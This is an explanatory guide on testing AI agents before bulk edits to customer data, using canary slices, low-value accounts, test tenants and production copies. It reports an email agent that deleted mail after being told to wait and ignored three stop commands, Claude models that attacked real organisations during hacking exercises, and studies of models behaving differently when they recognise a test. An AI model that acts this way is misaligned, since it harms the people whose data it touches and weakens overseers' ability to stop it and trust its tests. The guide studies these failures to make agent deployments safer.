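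Starting with easy files is reasonable. Asana found that its agents copied good examples in the existing code, and each finished file may provide another. But the early success rate would be a poor forecast for the later files, which are harder. Asana didn't need such a forecast because its agents ran tests as they went and, according to OpenAI's *Asana cleared 5 years of engineering work in 2 weeks with Codex* (2026), an engineer reviewed every proposed change. Asana also tried a much more detailed prompt and other elaborate setups, and found that almost all of them made the results worse. Adding a sentence to the prompt for every failure could therefore make the results worse too.

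*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a larger job, in which Sumner had Claude translate the 1,448 source files of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, into Rust. He tried three files before the full run, with two reviewing agents for each, but doesn't say how he chose the files. About two minutes into the full run, the agents began to interfere with one another because they shared a copy of the code and some ran version-control commands that put aside or discarded work in progress. Whichever three files he chose, the trial could have revealed this problem only if many agents had been working at the same time.

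The finished program passed all of Bun's tests, which make more than a million checks on some platforms. It still had 19 known regressions, things that worked before the rewrite and then broke, which the team has since fixed. Many involved code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one command ran in every version of the old program but disappeared from the release version of the new one.

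As with the slice in the billing example, the agents corrected the code until the tests passed, so passing them was no longer independent evidence that the program worked. Nineteen regressions is still a small number for more than half a million lines of code, and the tests were clearly the main reason the program was usable. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model, so this is not an outside assessment.

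### Why careless slices cost less in code

These teams could choose their first files casually because they had two protections that an operator editing customer accounts often lacks. The first is an automatic check for each item. When people can examine only a few results, they have to infer the rest from that sample. A script that tests every file finds failures wherever they are, so the sample only has to help with repairs. A billing account usually has no such test, so a person has to judge the result.

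The other protection is that the edits are easy to discard. A bad conversion stays in a separate copy of the code until someone merges it, so a failed attempt wastes some computing time and perhaps a few minutes of a reviewer's attention. Airbnb could therefore retry a file 100 times. An agent that made 100 attempts at a live billing account might send a customer several wrong invoices before it got one right.

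Neither protection is complete. The tests missed Bun's regressions, and a system can undo only the changes it records. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's checkpoints, which restore files to an earlier state, don't cover changes made by shell commands or outside processes. If a code migration also updates a live database, restoring the files doesn't undo the database changes.

Some of the same protections can apply to customer data. In the billing job, a script could compare every linked account's new address with its parent's and set aside any accounts where the two differ, including subsidiaries that pay their own bills. The operator could use the failures to improve the instruction, much as Airbnb did. To find mistakes that the script can't recognise, the operator still needs a person to examine a fresh random slice, and the accounts in that slice belong to real customers.

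## Low-value slices: starting where damage costs least

A slice of customer accounts puts real customers at risk, so many operators start with those who would lose least. A low-value slice contains real items that the operator picks because damage to them would matter little, such as free accounts, accounts nobody has opened for a year, or a minor product's repositories.

### Value, chance of failure and reversibility

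An item's value here means how much harm would result from damaging it. This is separate from how likely the agent is to damage the item and whether anyone can undo the damage. People often call an account "low-risk" without saying which of these they mean, and an agent may guess wrong. An agent told to start with the low-risk accounts might pick low-value ones or ones it expects to edit correctly. Starting with low-value accounts limits the harm and may reveal faults as well as starting with any others would, while accounts the agent expects to edit correctly are unlikely to reveal any.

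An item's value doesn't determine how easily a change to it can be undone. A large customer's billing address matters a great deal, but the operator can restore it in seconds if they saved the old one. Nobody can take back an email to a free customer, even though it may matter little. Reversibility can also depend on how many items are damaged, as Atlassian found when it had hundreds of sites to restore.

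The harm from a mistake also depends on whose losses the operator counts. A company may lose nothing when a free account breaks, but the account's owner may run a small business on it. Cloudflare, whose network sits between websites and their visitors to speed up traffic and block attacks, gives free services to some organisations that would suffer badly from a failure. Cloudflare's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for 2024 lists more than 2,900 public-interest groups, including journalists who report on repressive regimes, and more than 425 US state and local election websites. If a company chose the first accounts by lowest revenue alone, the agent would start with groups like these. The company can easily class them separately, but somebody has to think of doing so. The operator might also ask how many people depend on an account, whether money moves through it and whether a deadline is near.

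### The case for starting low

If a mistake damages every account, the operator may as well find it on the accounts where damage does the least harm. Suppose that damaging a free account does one unit of harm and damaging a paying account does 100. The mistake would show up in any of three slices of 200 accounts, but it would do 200 units of harm in a slice of free accounts, about 2,180 in a random slice with about 20 paying accounts, and 20,000 in a slice of linked accounts that are all paying.

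Cloudflare has long released its software first where a fault would do the least damage. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) describes four steps. New code goes first to a network location that only employees use, then to one called PIG (for guinea pig), where it handles a small part of the traffic from non-paying customers. Next it goes to three locations with both paying and non-paying customers, and finally to the rest of the world. The process takes hours or days.

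Cloudflare's firewall rules skipped these steps so that the company could respond quickly to new attacks. On 2 July 2019 an engineer released a rule with a badly written search pattern. The rule reached the whole network within seconds, and running the pattern used up the capacity of the processors that handled web traffic. Websites behind Cloudflare were down for 27 minutes. The rule was in a trial mode that blocked nothing, but the machines still had to run the pattern.

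Graham-Cumming, then Cloudflare's chief technology officer, said in The Register's *Cloudflare gave everyone a 30-minute break from a chunk of the internet* that the fault "should have been caught easily". He was probably right, because the rule overloaded machines worldwide, so trying it first on a small group of free customers would very likely have revealed the fault. The engineers also protected paying customers when testing the repair, by moving their traffic away from a single city and then trying the repair there on part of the remaining traffic.

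An order like this protects customers only from the changes that follow it. Cloudflare's software releases still went to employees first and then to a growing share of customers, "starting with free users", according to its *Code Orange* (2025). However, the company had two more large outages in November and December 2025, both started by configuration changes that went everywhere at once.

By May 2026 Cloudflare had started releasing configuration changes gradually too. It had divided Workers, its service for running customers' programs, into separate copies for different groups of customers. One copy handles only free customers and gets each change first. The least critical copies also get updates faster and more often. Cloudflare expects a bad release to affect only a small percentage of free customers before the system detects the problem and restores the old version.

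Releasing to free customers first works if they use whatever the release breaks. Some faults at Cloudflare affect only part of the network. The December outage, for example, affected 28% of the applications behind it.

### Valuable accounts are often harder to edit

In the billing example, the agent corrupts only paying accounts, so a slice of free accounts passes and the full run does 20,000 units of damage. A slice with 20 linked accounts would result in about 800 units of damage and almost certainly stop the run.

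This could easily happen outside the example, because customers who spend more tend to have more complicated accounts. According to Cloudflare's annual report, customers can join with one product and add others over time, and large customers often start with part of their needs and expand from there. The report also lists as a business risk that Cloudflare may fail to help large customers use its products in the way that they, their industry or their regulators require. This is evidence that valuable accounts are more complicated, though it doesn't prove that agents fail on them more often.

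There are exceptions. A large customer may have a single subscription renewed once a year, while an abandoned free account may contain data in a format the company stopped using long ago. Graham-Cumming told The Register that Cloudflare's updates go to employees and then to a small group of customers who "do naughty things". If these are the non-paying customers he describes in his own account, Cloudflare's early traffic is useful because it is unusual and disrupting it does little damage.

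An operator can check a list with one database query that compares the values in each field for free and paying accounts. In the example, the parent-company field is blank on every free account, so running the agent on free accounts can't show what it does when that field is filled in. The query won't reveal differences that no field records, such as a special arrangement a salesperson agreed to by phone.

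### Uber's order of importance

Uber keeps the code for thousands of its services in a few shared repositories. One change to its repository for Go code could affect almost 3,000 services (Uber, 2024), but most changes affect few. Uber's *Controlling the Rollout of Large-Scale Monorepo Changes* reports that, of 500,000 changes, 1.4% affected more than 100 services and 0.3% affected more than 1,000. These large changes resemble bulk operations because one instruction reaches many separate items.

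Uber ranks its services from tier 5, the least critical, to tier 0, the most critical. A set percentage of tier 5 services must adopt a large change successfully before the system allows automatic releases to tier 4, and so on up the ranking. If too many services fail, the system blocks the change and notifies its author.

Starting with the less important services delays the critical ones. Uber's first settings held critical services back for so long that new features were late. A simulation predicted that tier 1 services would wait 40 hours even in the best case. The engineers used the simulator to find settings that should release every tier within 24 hours, and the first few large changes matched its predictions well.

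A weakness of Uber's order is that the services that go first may be worse at revealing a problem than the ones they protect. Uber says that many services detect faults well during a release, "in particular critical ones". It is considering giving more weight to results from services that are known to detect faults well.

Customer accounts may have the same weakness if the operator relies on complaints to detect damage. Suppose a fault affects 5% of all accounts, so a slice of 200 contains about ten damaged ones. If each affected paying customer has a 50% chance of reporting the damage, a slice of paying accounts produces at least one report about 99% of the time. If free customers report only 2% of such damage, perhaps because they have nobody to call, a slice of free accounts produces at least one report about 18% of the time. The operator can avoid this problem by checking the edited accounts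 directly.

Uber also used the system to release updates to hundreds of services that run machine-learning models. These services differ only in their configuration, so a fault in one is likely to appear in the others. This makes it especially sensible to update the least important services first.

### AWS's quiet and busy regions

AWS also begins where a failure would do little harm, but it moves to a busy region next. In comments to NIST, the US standards agency, AWS (2021) reproduced an article in which its engineer Clare Liguori describes how a typical team releases a change to its geographic regions in waves. The first wave goes to a region with few requests, which limits the possible damage. The second goes to a region with many requests, where "it is highly likely that customers will exercise all the new code paths". In Liguori's example, the third wave covers three regions, the fourth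 up to 12, and the fifth the rest.

AWS's guidance to its customers likewise recommends starting with few requests. Unlike free accounts, a quiet region may have customers as important as those elsewhere, but a mistake there spoils fewer requests. AWS can therefore limit the damage without leaving out large customers, although a quiet region may still lack some rare kinds of use.

Some faults also take longer to appear when the load is light. AWS therefore pauses longest after the first region, for 12 hours or more, while the pause after a later wave can be as short as two to four hours. A team can also require a minimum amount of evidence, such as 100 requests to a particular function, before the release continues.

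Waiting is less useful in a bulk edit, but the minimum count is easy to adopt. An operator can require the agent to edit 20 linked accounts correctly before it continues, so that free accounts alone are never enough, however many it has handled.

### A formula that allows for cost

Neyman allocation, which gives more places to strata with varied outcomes, assumes that every place in the slice costs the same. Survey researchers have an extended version for cases where it doesn't:

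*n* ∝ *N* × *S* / √*c*

For each stratum, *n* is the number of places, *N* the number of items on the list, *S* the standard deviation of their outcomes and *c* the cost per item. In a survey, *c* is usually the cost of an interview. An operator can instead use the cost of the damage if the edit goes wrong.

The square root comes from balancing precision against cost. Each stratum adds about *W*²*S*²/*n* to the variance of the estimated failure rate, where *W* is its share of the list. One more place in the stratum reduces this by about *W*²*S*²/*n*² and costs *c*. If one stratum offered a larger reduction per unit of cost than another, the operator could improve the estimate by moving budget to it. The best allocation therefore makes *W*²*S*²/(*n*²*c*) equal in every stratum. Solving for *n* gives the formula, since *W* is proportional to *N*.

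In the billing example, the costs are 1 for a free account and 100 for a paying one. Suppose the operator doesn't know which group varies more and assumes *S* is the same for both. The free accounts then have a weight of 90,000 and the paying accounts 10,000/√100, or 1,000. The ratio is 90 to 1, so a slice of 182 accounts contains 180 free accounts and two paying ones. If the agent damaged all of them, the cost would be 380 units.

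If the assumption about *S* is right, the slice estimates the overall failure rate about as precisely as 105 accounts drawn in proportion to the list. A proportional slice that put the same 380 units at risk would have only about 35 accounts.

But the slice has only about a 4% chance of revealing the fault. The agent corrupts 2% of paying accounts, so the chance that it corrupts at least one of the two in the slice is 1 − 0.98². A simple random slice of 182 accounts would reveal the fault about 31% of the time.

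A better guess about *S* helps a little. An operator who expected failure rates of 0.1% for free accounts and 2% for paying accounts would include about nine paying accounts, which raises the chance to 17%. The formula still gives paying accounts few places because they count for only a tenth of the average it estimates.

For the same 380 units, the operator could have the agent edit 80 free accounts and three linked ones, which would reveal the fault 78% of the time. The formula is useful for forecasting how many accounts a full run would damage, but an operator deciding whether to let the agent continue should choose accounts based on which faults are likely.

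### Cheap accounts of a difficult kind

An operator who has divided the list into strata can look for low-value accounts within a difficult stratum. Some of the 500 linked accounts may belong to small subsidiaries that won't receive an invoice for several weeks. The operator could draw 20 accounts at random from the 100 linked accounts with the least at stake.

The agent corrupts 40% of linked accounts in general. If it corrupts the same share of these accounts, the slice will almost certainly reveal the fault. If small subsidiaries are simpler and the agent corrupts only 20% of them, the chance of revealing the fault is still about 99%.

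The fault might also affect only large companies, perhaps because they have several billing contacts. The 20 small subsidiaries would then pass, and the operator would learn nothing about the others. After the small ones pass, the operator can then have the agent edit a few larger linked accounts, with someone checking each before the agent continues.

### Whether small customers should go first

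A company that always starts with free customers puts them at greater risk to protect its paying customers. The usual defence is that free customers benefit from the service without paying. Cloudflare says in its annual report that the quality of its service depends on what customers pay, and that free customers use spare capacity. It also says that free customers benefit its network and product development. Going first could be seen as part of that bargain. With software, it also has advantages, since free customers of Workers may see more faults but get improvements and repairs sooner.

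This defence is weaker for a bulk edit, because a customer gains nothing from having a billing address rewritten a day earlier. Free customers may also not know that they go first, and if they don't, they can't weigh that risk when choosing a plan as they can weigh its missing features.

The extra risk can be small, however. If the operator draws 200 accounts at random from the whole list, every account has a 0.2% chance of going first. If the operator draws only from the 90,000 free accounts, each has a 0.22% chance. The increase is small because free accounts are most of the list. If there were only 1,000 free accounts, each would have a 20% chance.

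The choice of accounts matters more when the operation repeats. If the company starts with the same 200 free accounts every month, those customers go first twelve times a year. If it draws a new 200 from the 90,000 free accounts each month, a given account has about a 2.6% chance of going first at least once in a year. Changing the salt for each job produces a new draw.

Rotating which accounts go first spreads the risk, but customers still haven't agreed to it. At a minimum, a company could say on its pricing page that free accounts receive some changes first, and let customers opt out if a failure would be serious for them, as it might be for a small clinic. It could also ask for volunteers, as browser makers do for test versions, and offer them a discount or faster support. Recruiting volunteers takes time, so it suits planned operations better than urgent repairs. The company would still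 have to restore any account the agent damaged.

Volunteers aren't typical customers either. They may be more technical and have tidier accounts, and companies with complicated arrangements may be reluctant to join. If 5% of ordinary customers volunteer but only 1% of those with linked accounts do, the volunteers will have 4,975 ordinary accounts and five linked ones. A random slice of 200 volunteers would reveal the fault in the linked accounts only about 8% of the time, compared with 33% for a random slice of the whole list.

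Deliberately including all five linked volunteers raises the chance to about 92%, if the agent fails on them as often as on other linked accounts. Volunteers also tend to notice and report faults, which free customers in general may not do.

Sometimes no owner of a linked account will volunteer it for a test. The operator then has to test the agent on a few accounts without their owners' agreement or let it edit all 500 without a test. Testing on a few is easier to justify, and the operator can choose them at random, warn their owners and have someone ready to restore the accounts.

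## Internal accounts, test tenants and copies of production

An operator who doesn't want to test on customers at all can start somewhere that involves none. There are four common places, and people tend to call all of them "test accounts":

- Employees' own accounts are real accounts on the live system whose owners work for the company.
- A test tenant is an account or workspace that holds no real customer. It usually sits on the live system, beside the customers' workspaces.
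- A staging system is a separate installation of the software, usually filled with invented data.
- A production copy is a clone of the real data. Changes to it have no effect on the original.

All four can reveal a syntax error or a command that changes the wrong field. They differ in what else they can show.

| Starting place | Permissions | Odd data | Volume | Real recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
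| Employees' accounts | Partly, since staff may have extra rights | Rarely | No | Colleagues only |
| Test tenant | Yes, if its settings match a customer's | Only what somebody invents | Only if somebody fills it | No |
| Staging system | Only if its settings match production | Only what somebody invents | Only if somebody fills it | No |
| Production copy | Only if the permissions are copied too | Yes | Yes, if the copy is complete | No |

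Employees' accounts are the only ones of the four that real people use. If the agent sends a confusing email, a colleague will receive it and probably mention it. But companies often don't charge their staff, so these accounts may have no invoices, tax numbers or expired cards. In the billing example, no employee's account is likely to have a parent company, so the agent would edit them all correctly.

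A test tenant is a good place to check permissions. The operator can check whether the agent's credentials let it change a billing address, and whether they also let it delete the whole account, which they should not. The operator can add linked accounts to the tenant, but only if they already know that linked accounts matter. New test accounts also lack the history of real ones, such as fields written by software the company has since retired.

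A staging system is safer than a test tenant if a command runs out of control, because customers' data is stored elsewhere. It can also hold a million invented accounts, enough to test the load on the system, although a program that generates that many tends to make them much alike. However, permissions, settings and even IDs in staging may differ from those in production, as the IDs did in Atlassian's staging test.

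A production copy includes the unusual accounts that nobody has thought of. In the billing example, the agent could edit all 500 linked accounts in a copy and corrupt 200 of them without harming anybody. An operator who checked 20 of the 500 at random would almost certainly notice the corruption.

### A small inbox and a large one

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, used an open-source agent called OpenClaw to help sort her email. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, it had worked well for weeks on what she called her "toy inbox". In February 2026 she gave it her real inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

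The agent started deleting mail anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes a screenshot of the chat, which includes a command to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of mail to keep. Yue told the agent three times to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., but it carried on, so she ran to the computer hosting it and shut it down there. Windows Central reports that hundreds of emails were lost.

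Yue blamed the size of the inbox. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the software around the model replaces the history with a summary, a step called compaction. Yue said that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that the summary left out her instruction to wait.

That is her own diagnosis, and she did not claim it was complete. When someone suggested that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also attributes the explanation to her.

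If she is right, more weeks with the toy inbox would not have helped, because it was too small to trigger compaction. Any short trial would have missed the fault, including a canary slice of the real inbox, because the fault came from the length of the session. Twenty real messages take up about as little of the model's history as 20 toy ones.

A trial can expose this kind of fault only if it is as long as the real job. Yue could have used a copy of her real inbox, or filled the toy inbox with thousands of old newsletters. Newsletters would work here because only the volume matters, though they are poor test data for most purposes.

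She could also have made the real job more like the trial by having the agent handle 50 messages, stop, and start again with an empty history and the original instruction. No session would then be longer than one that had already worked. Giving the agent credentials that can read mail but not delete it would protect her more, because compaction can't change what the mail server allows.

The toy inbox would also have been a good place to practise stopping the agent. Sending "stop" from a phone during a long deletion of junk mail might have shown that the message had no effect.

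### Cloudflare's outage of February 2026

At Cloudflare, a scheduled program caused a similar failure with no AI agent involved. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, and Cloudflare announces to other networks that it will carry traffic for them. Staff used to remove prefixes by hand when customers asked. Engineers then wrote a clean-up task that was supposed to fetch the prefixes awaiting deletion and delete them automatically.

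Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the task requested these prefixes with a filter that had no value. The receiving system ignored the filter and returned every customer prefix. The task started deleting them at 17:56, and an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 prefixes, which cut some customers' services off from the internet. Cloudflare restored the last of the prefixes at 23:03.

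Cloudflare had tested the change, but Tuber and Trumic say that neither its staging data, which matched production "as closely as possible", nor its mock data was sufficient in this case. They don't explain what the mock data lacked. One possibility is that every prefix in it was awaiting deletion, so the correct request and the faulty one would have returned the same list and the test would have passed.

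A trial therefore needs some items that the agent should leave alone, and somebody has to check that they haven't changed. In the billing job, the operator could put 200 accounts in the test tenant and only 100 of them on the target list.

Better data might not have been enough, because engineers had tested the steps a customer would take to remove a prefix, but not the clean-up task acting by itself. The customer's steps worked in testing and would also have worked on a perfect copy of production.

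A trial in a test tenant on the live system could have deleted real customers' prefixes if the task relied on a similar filter to stay inside the tenant, because the faulty request ignored its filter. The operator should give the agent credentials that work only inside the tenant, instead of relying on the command being tested to stay there.

The task also happened to disrupt Cloudflare's own website for 1.1.1.1, its public service for looking up internet addresses. Failures there alerted staff 17 minutes after the deletions began. By then, the task would have deleted about 370 prefixes if it worked at an even pace. If it had started with Cloudflare's own prefixes and then waited for a check, the first deletion would probably have revealed the mistake, since nobody had asked to remove them.

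Cloudflare plans to add monitoring that halts changes that happen too fast or too broadly. Counting the prefixes on the list would also have caught this fault before any deletion, because the list contained every customer prefix instead of only the ones customers had asked to remove.

### When the model recognises a trial

Cloudflare's script would have sent the same faulty request whether or not the prefixes were real. A language model, however, reads the data it works on. It can easily recognize that a workspace called "Test Company" with five customers, all with addresses at example.com, is a trial. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If the model is more or less careful there as a result, the trial is a poor guide to how it will treat real customers.

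Models are fairly good at telling evaluations from real use when asked to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 746 records of AI conversations and agent sessions, 413 from evaluations and the rest from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

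One of the questions in their set was whether a subtly wrong answer would be likely to harm anyone in the real world. A wrong answer in a test tenant is unlikely to, and many models could probably work that out.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an attempt to measure what models detect but don't mention. One copy of the model describes another copy's internal activity, a long list of numbers, in words. A third copy tries to rebuild the numbers from the description, and training rewards descriptions that make this possible.

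The descriptions showed signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time in a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while writing code, though Claude never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and below 1% for real conversations. These numbers are uncertain because the method sometimes invents details, and Anthropic tries to confirm its findings in other ways before trusting them.

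There is also evidence that recognising a test changes what models do. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. A model took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and fewer when they inserted reasoning about being evaluated. OpenAI says that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which test whether models behave as their developers intend.

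Conversely, Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave badly in a simulation because it has worked out that its actions there have no consequences.

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the "evaluation differential" as the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in ordinary use. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, which looks acceptable under a 10% limit. But if the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25%.

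A test tenant can also hide mistakes if the agent is more careful with accounts that look invented. Suppose the agent corrupts 40% of real linked accounts but only 5% of those that look invented, because it double-checks its work on them. A test with 20 invented linked accounts would then have a 64% chance of revealing the fault (1 − 0.95^20), compared with over 99.9% for a test with 20 real ones.

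An operator also shouldn't combine the results from test accounts and real ones. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an overall average can't reveal the difference between the two groups. For example, if half the accounts are tests, an agent that corrupts every real account and no test account has the same overall corruption rate as one that corrupts half of each group.

If the agent recognizes that it is in a trial, this mainly weakens the evidence from a pass. A failure is still useful, because it proves that the agent can make that mistake.

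It is unclear how much of this applies to routine work. Much of the research concerns deception, sabotage or destructive actions, where a model that suspects a test has an obvious reason to behave well. It has less reason to act differently when changing a billing address, and none of these studies measured whether models edit customer records more carefully in a test tenant. A more ordinary difference seems more likely. For instance, the agent might ignore a missing tax number because it assumes whoever made the test account left it out.

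### Taking real systems for a test

Models can also mistake real systems for test systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic says that when Claude reached real systems, it "treated them as part of the exercise".

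Anthropic found the incidents in a review of 141,006 runs. Only six runs were involved, but they show how differently the models handled signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose domain name matched that of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.
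- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. The model had noted early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks said 2026.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application, later concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

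The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison. Anthropic also considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though it is judging its own products.

An operator should avoid telling an agent that "this is only a test", because the agent may then be careless with real accounts if its credentials also work on production. The same could happen if the agent moves from the test tenant to the real accounts in one session, because its history still describes the work as a trial. It's safer to give the same neutral instruction in both places and to start a new session for the real accounts.

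The instruction should also list the systems the agent may touch. Anthropic thinks such a list would probably have prevented its incidents. But the operator still has to block access to everything else. Anthropic's prompt said there was no internet access, but nobody had checked whether this was true.

### Making a trial look real

A model can recognise a trial from the task it is given or from the surroundings in which it works. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated these two clues in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They summarised tasks from logs of the UK AI Security Institute's own work with Claude Code, then had models do those tasks in an imitation of Claude Code, where another model simulated the user and the tool outputs.

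The models could hardly distinguish these imitations from the real sessions. Most did worse than chance at picking the evaluation out of a pair, and the best was right 62% of the time. But when the task offered a chance to sabotage safety research, the models still rated the session as more test-like than real work.

This is encouraging for bulk operations. Changing a billing address is an ordinary task, so if the surroundings are realistic, little may distinguish the trial from real use. An unusual task is less of a problem than it seems if the real job is equally unusual. Souly and colleagues observe that the model would be just as suspicious in real use, so the trial would still represent it.

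The models in that study date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to make safety tests more lifelike. The model running the test drafted several versions of each message or tool reply, revised them after criticism from a copy of the model under test, and used the version that the copy judged most realistic. The researchers then showed the tested model the result beside a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the test half the time.

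Claude Opus 4.8 chose the improved test 7% of the time, up from 2%, and GPT-5.5 chose it 6% of the time, up from 1%. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 10% to 26%. These were tests for misconduct, and the task itself was often suspicious, so a trial of a billing edit might not be as easy to recognise. The tests also drifted from their original purpose as they became more realistic. A test tenant could drift in a similar way if somebody replaced its edge cases with ordinary accounts to make it look natural.

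An operator can remove the most obvious clues that a run is a test with little effort. The agent should have the same tools and instructions as in the real job, and the accounts should have plausible names and some history. Staff still need to know which accounts are invented, but they can record this in a separate list that the agent can't read.

The operator can also search the agent's logs for remarks such as "this appears to be a dummy account", and compare how often they occur in the trial and in real work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a check on a new language model. On most of its safety tests, the model mentioned being tested about as often as it did in real use. A high rate in the trial is a warning, but a low rate proves little because, as the report notes, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

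### Working on a production copy

A production copy saves the operator most of the work of inventing realistic data. It also lets the operator compare every record before and after the run, including those the agent shouldn't have touched. If the operator ran the real task on the copy, that comparison would reveal a fault like Cloudflare's.

An operator can save the edits the agent made in the copy of production, check a sample of them, and have a script apply them to the live accounts, so the agent doesn't have to redo the work. This is useful when the model considers each account afresh, since it might write something different the second time. The script should skip any account that has changed since the operator made the copy.

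The first difficulty is privacy, because a copy puts every customer's personal details in a second place, often with weaker security and more people who have access. The usual precaution is to mask the data, for example by replacing real names and addresses with invented ones. But masking can remove the oddities that made the copy useful. If it replaces an address field that contains "send bills to head office" with an ordinary street address, the test won't show how the agent handles that instruction. More careful masking keeps blank fields, unusual lengths and repeated values, but still loses the meaning of a note.

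Leaving out sensitive customers causes a different problem, as a study of real conversations shows. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests new models on ChatGPT conversations. The researchers remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations. In these tests, the models' awareness of being tested was much closer to its level in real use than it was in traditional evaluations.

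For privacy and technical reasons, they used only conversations from people who allowed their data to improve the models, and excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. They acknowledge that their estimates best represent the remaining conversations. In the billing job, large companies may have contracts that forbid copying their data. If those are the companies with linked accounts, the copy will contain no linked accounts and the agent will edit it without error.

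The forecasts were useful but sometimes badly wrong. Predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating called "calculator hacking". Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

One test ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own real use to find the cause of the forecast errors. The results should have matched production, so any difference had to come from the simulated environment, which turned out to cause most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about 2.5. Tools that depend on outside information were especially hard to imitate.

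An operator can run the same kind of check on a production copy. If the company saved a copy before last month's bulk operation, the operator can repeat that operation on it and compare the errors with those that occurred in production. If the copy produces far fewer errors, it is missing something that contributed to the real ones.

These tests often miss the agent's effects on outside systems. A production copy that still holds the live password for the email service can send messages to every real customer, so the operator has to disconnect it, usually by replacing each outside service with a stand-in that records the request and returns an invented reply. The operator can then read the emails the agent would have sent, but won't learn that the real email service blocks senders after 10,000 messages, or that a customer's accounting software rejects the new address.

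The Brazilian digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents with stand-ins of this kind. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which invented customers talk to the agent and a simulator answers the agent's requests to the bank's systems. The simulator has to be consistent, so if the agent looks up a card twice, the second answer should match the first unless something changed the card in between.

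Automatic scores for the simulated conversations closely matched the scores for real ones across four versions of one agent. Four versions is a small sample, and some of the authors work for the company that makes the simulator. The method let Nubank compare many models and settings in more than 16,000 simulated conversations without involving customers. When the bank tried the chosen model on real customers, the share of sessions resolved without a request for human help rose by 8.82 percentage points.

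Alcobaça and colleagues say that the simulation doesn't test Nubank's own systems. The bank uses it to decide which versions to put into a live trial with real customers.

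## Combining slices: a worked design

An operator can combine different kinds of slice. A production copy shows what the agent does to realistic data, a few linked accounts show whether it can handle a known difficulty, and a random draw gives some protection against difficulties nobody thought of. The operator can run them in that order and stop if one fails.

LinkedIn adopted a similar arrangement for releasing new website features. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, report that its teams released each feature to a growing share of users in about four steps, and spent nearly as long at 5% as at 50%. They recommend giving each phase one main purpose. The small early steps are meant to limit harm, so a team should leave them as soon as the risk looks tolerable. Careful measurement can wait until half the users have the feature, when the comparison with the other half is most precise.

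### The billing job from start to finish

The agent has to rewrite the billing details of 100,000 accounts and, unknown to the operator, corrupts 40% of the 500 linked ones.

The operator first freezes the list and runs the frozen-list test on it. The operator's system then takes the first 200 accounts of any kind in the hashed order as the random live slice, and the next 20 linked accounts as the second live slice. Drawing the random slice first gives every account the same chance of being in it. If the list passes the test, the operator can conclude that the slices and the remainder belong to the same job, but the test does not measure how well the agent edits.

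Next, the agent edits a copy of the production list. Microsoft's *service upgrade testing*, an archived blog post about Windows Live, warns against the common mistake of testing a new version only on data created with that version when customers already have data of their own. A script compares every record before and after the run, and people check 20 linked accounts and 200 random ones. None of these accounts should be in the live slices, because the operator may revise the instruction after reading the failures.

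In a complete copy, the 20 linked accounts will almost certainly reveal the fault without affecting any customer. If everything passes, the operator can conclude that the agent seldom makes visible mistakes on the data in the copy. The test doesn't cover live permissions, outside services or any accounts missing from the copy. Crameri, Knežević and colleagues surveyed 50 system administrators for *Staged Deployment in Mirage, an Integrated Software Upgrade Testing and Distribution System* (2007), and 48% had seen upgrade problems get past their initial testing. Only four tested on machines configured identically to the real ones. The survey was small and its respondents volunteered, but it is a reason to continue with live accounts after the copy passes.

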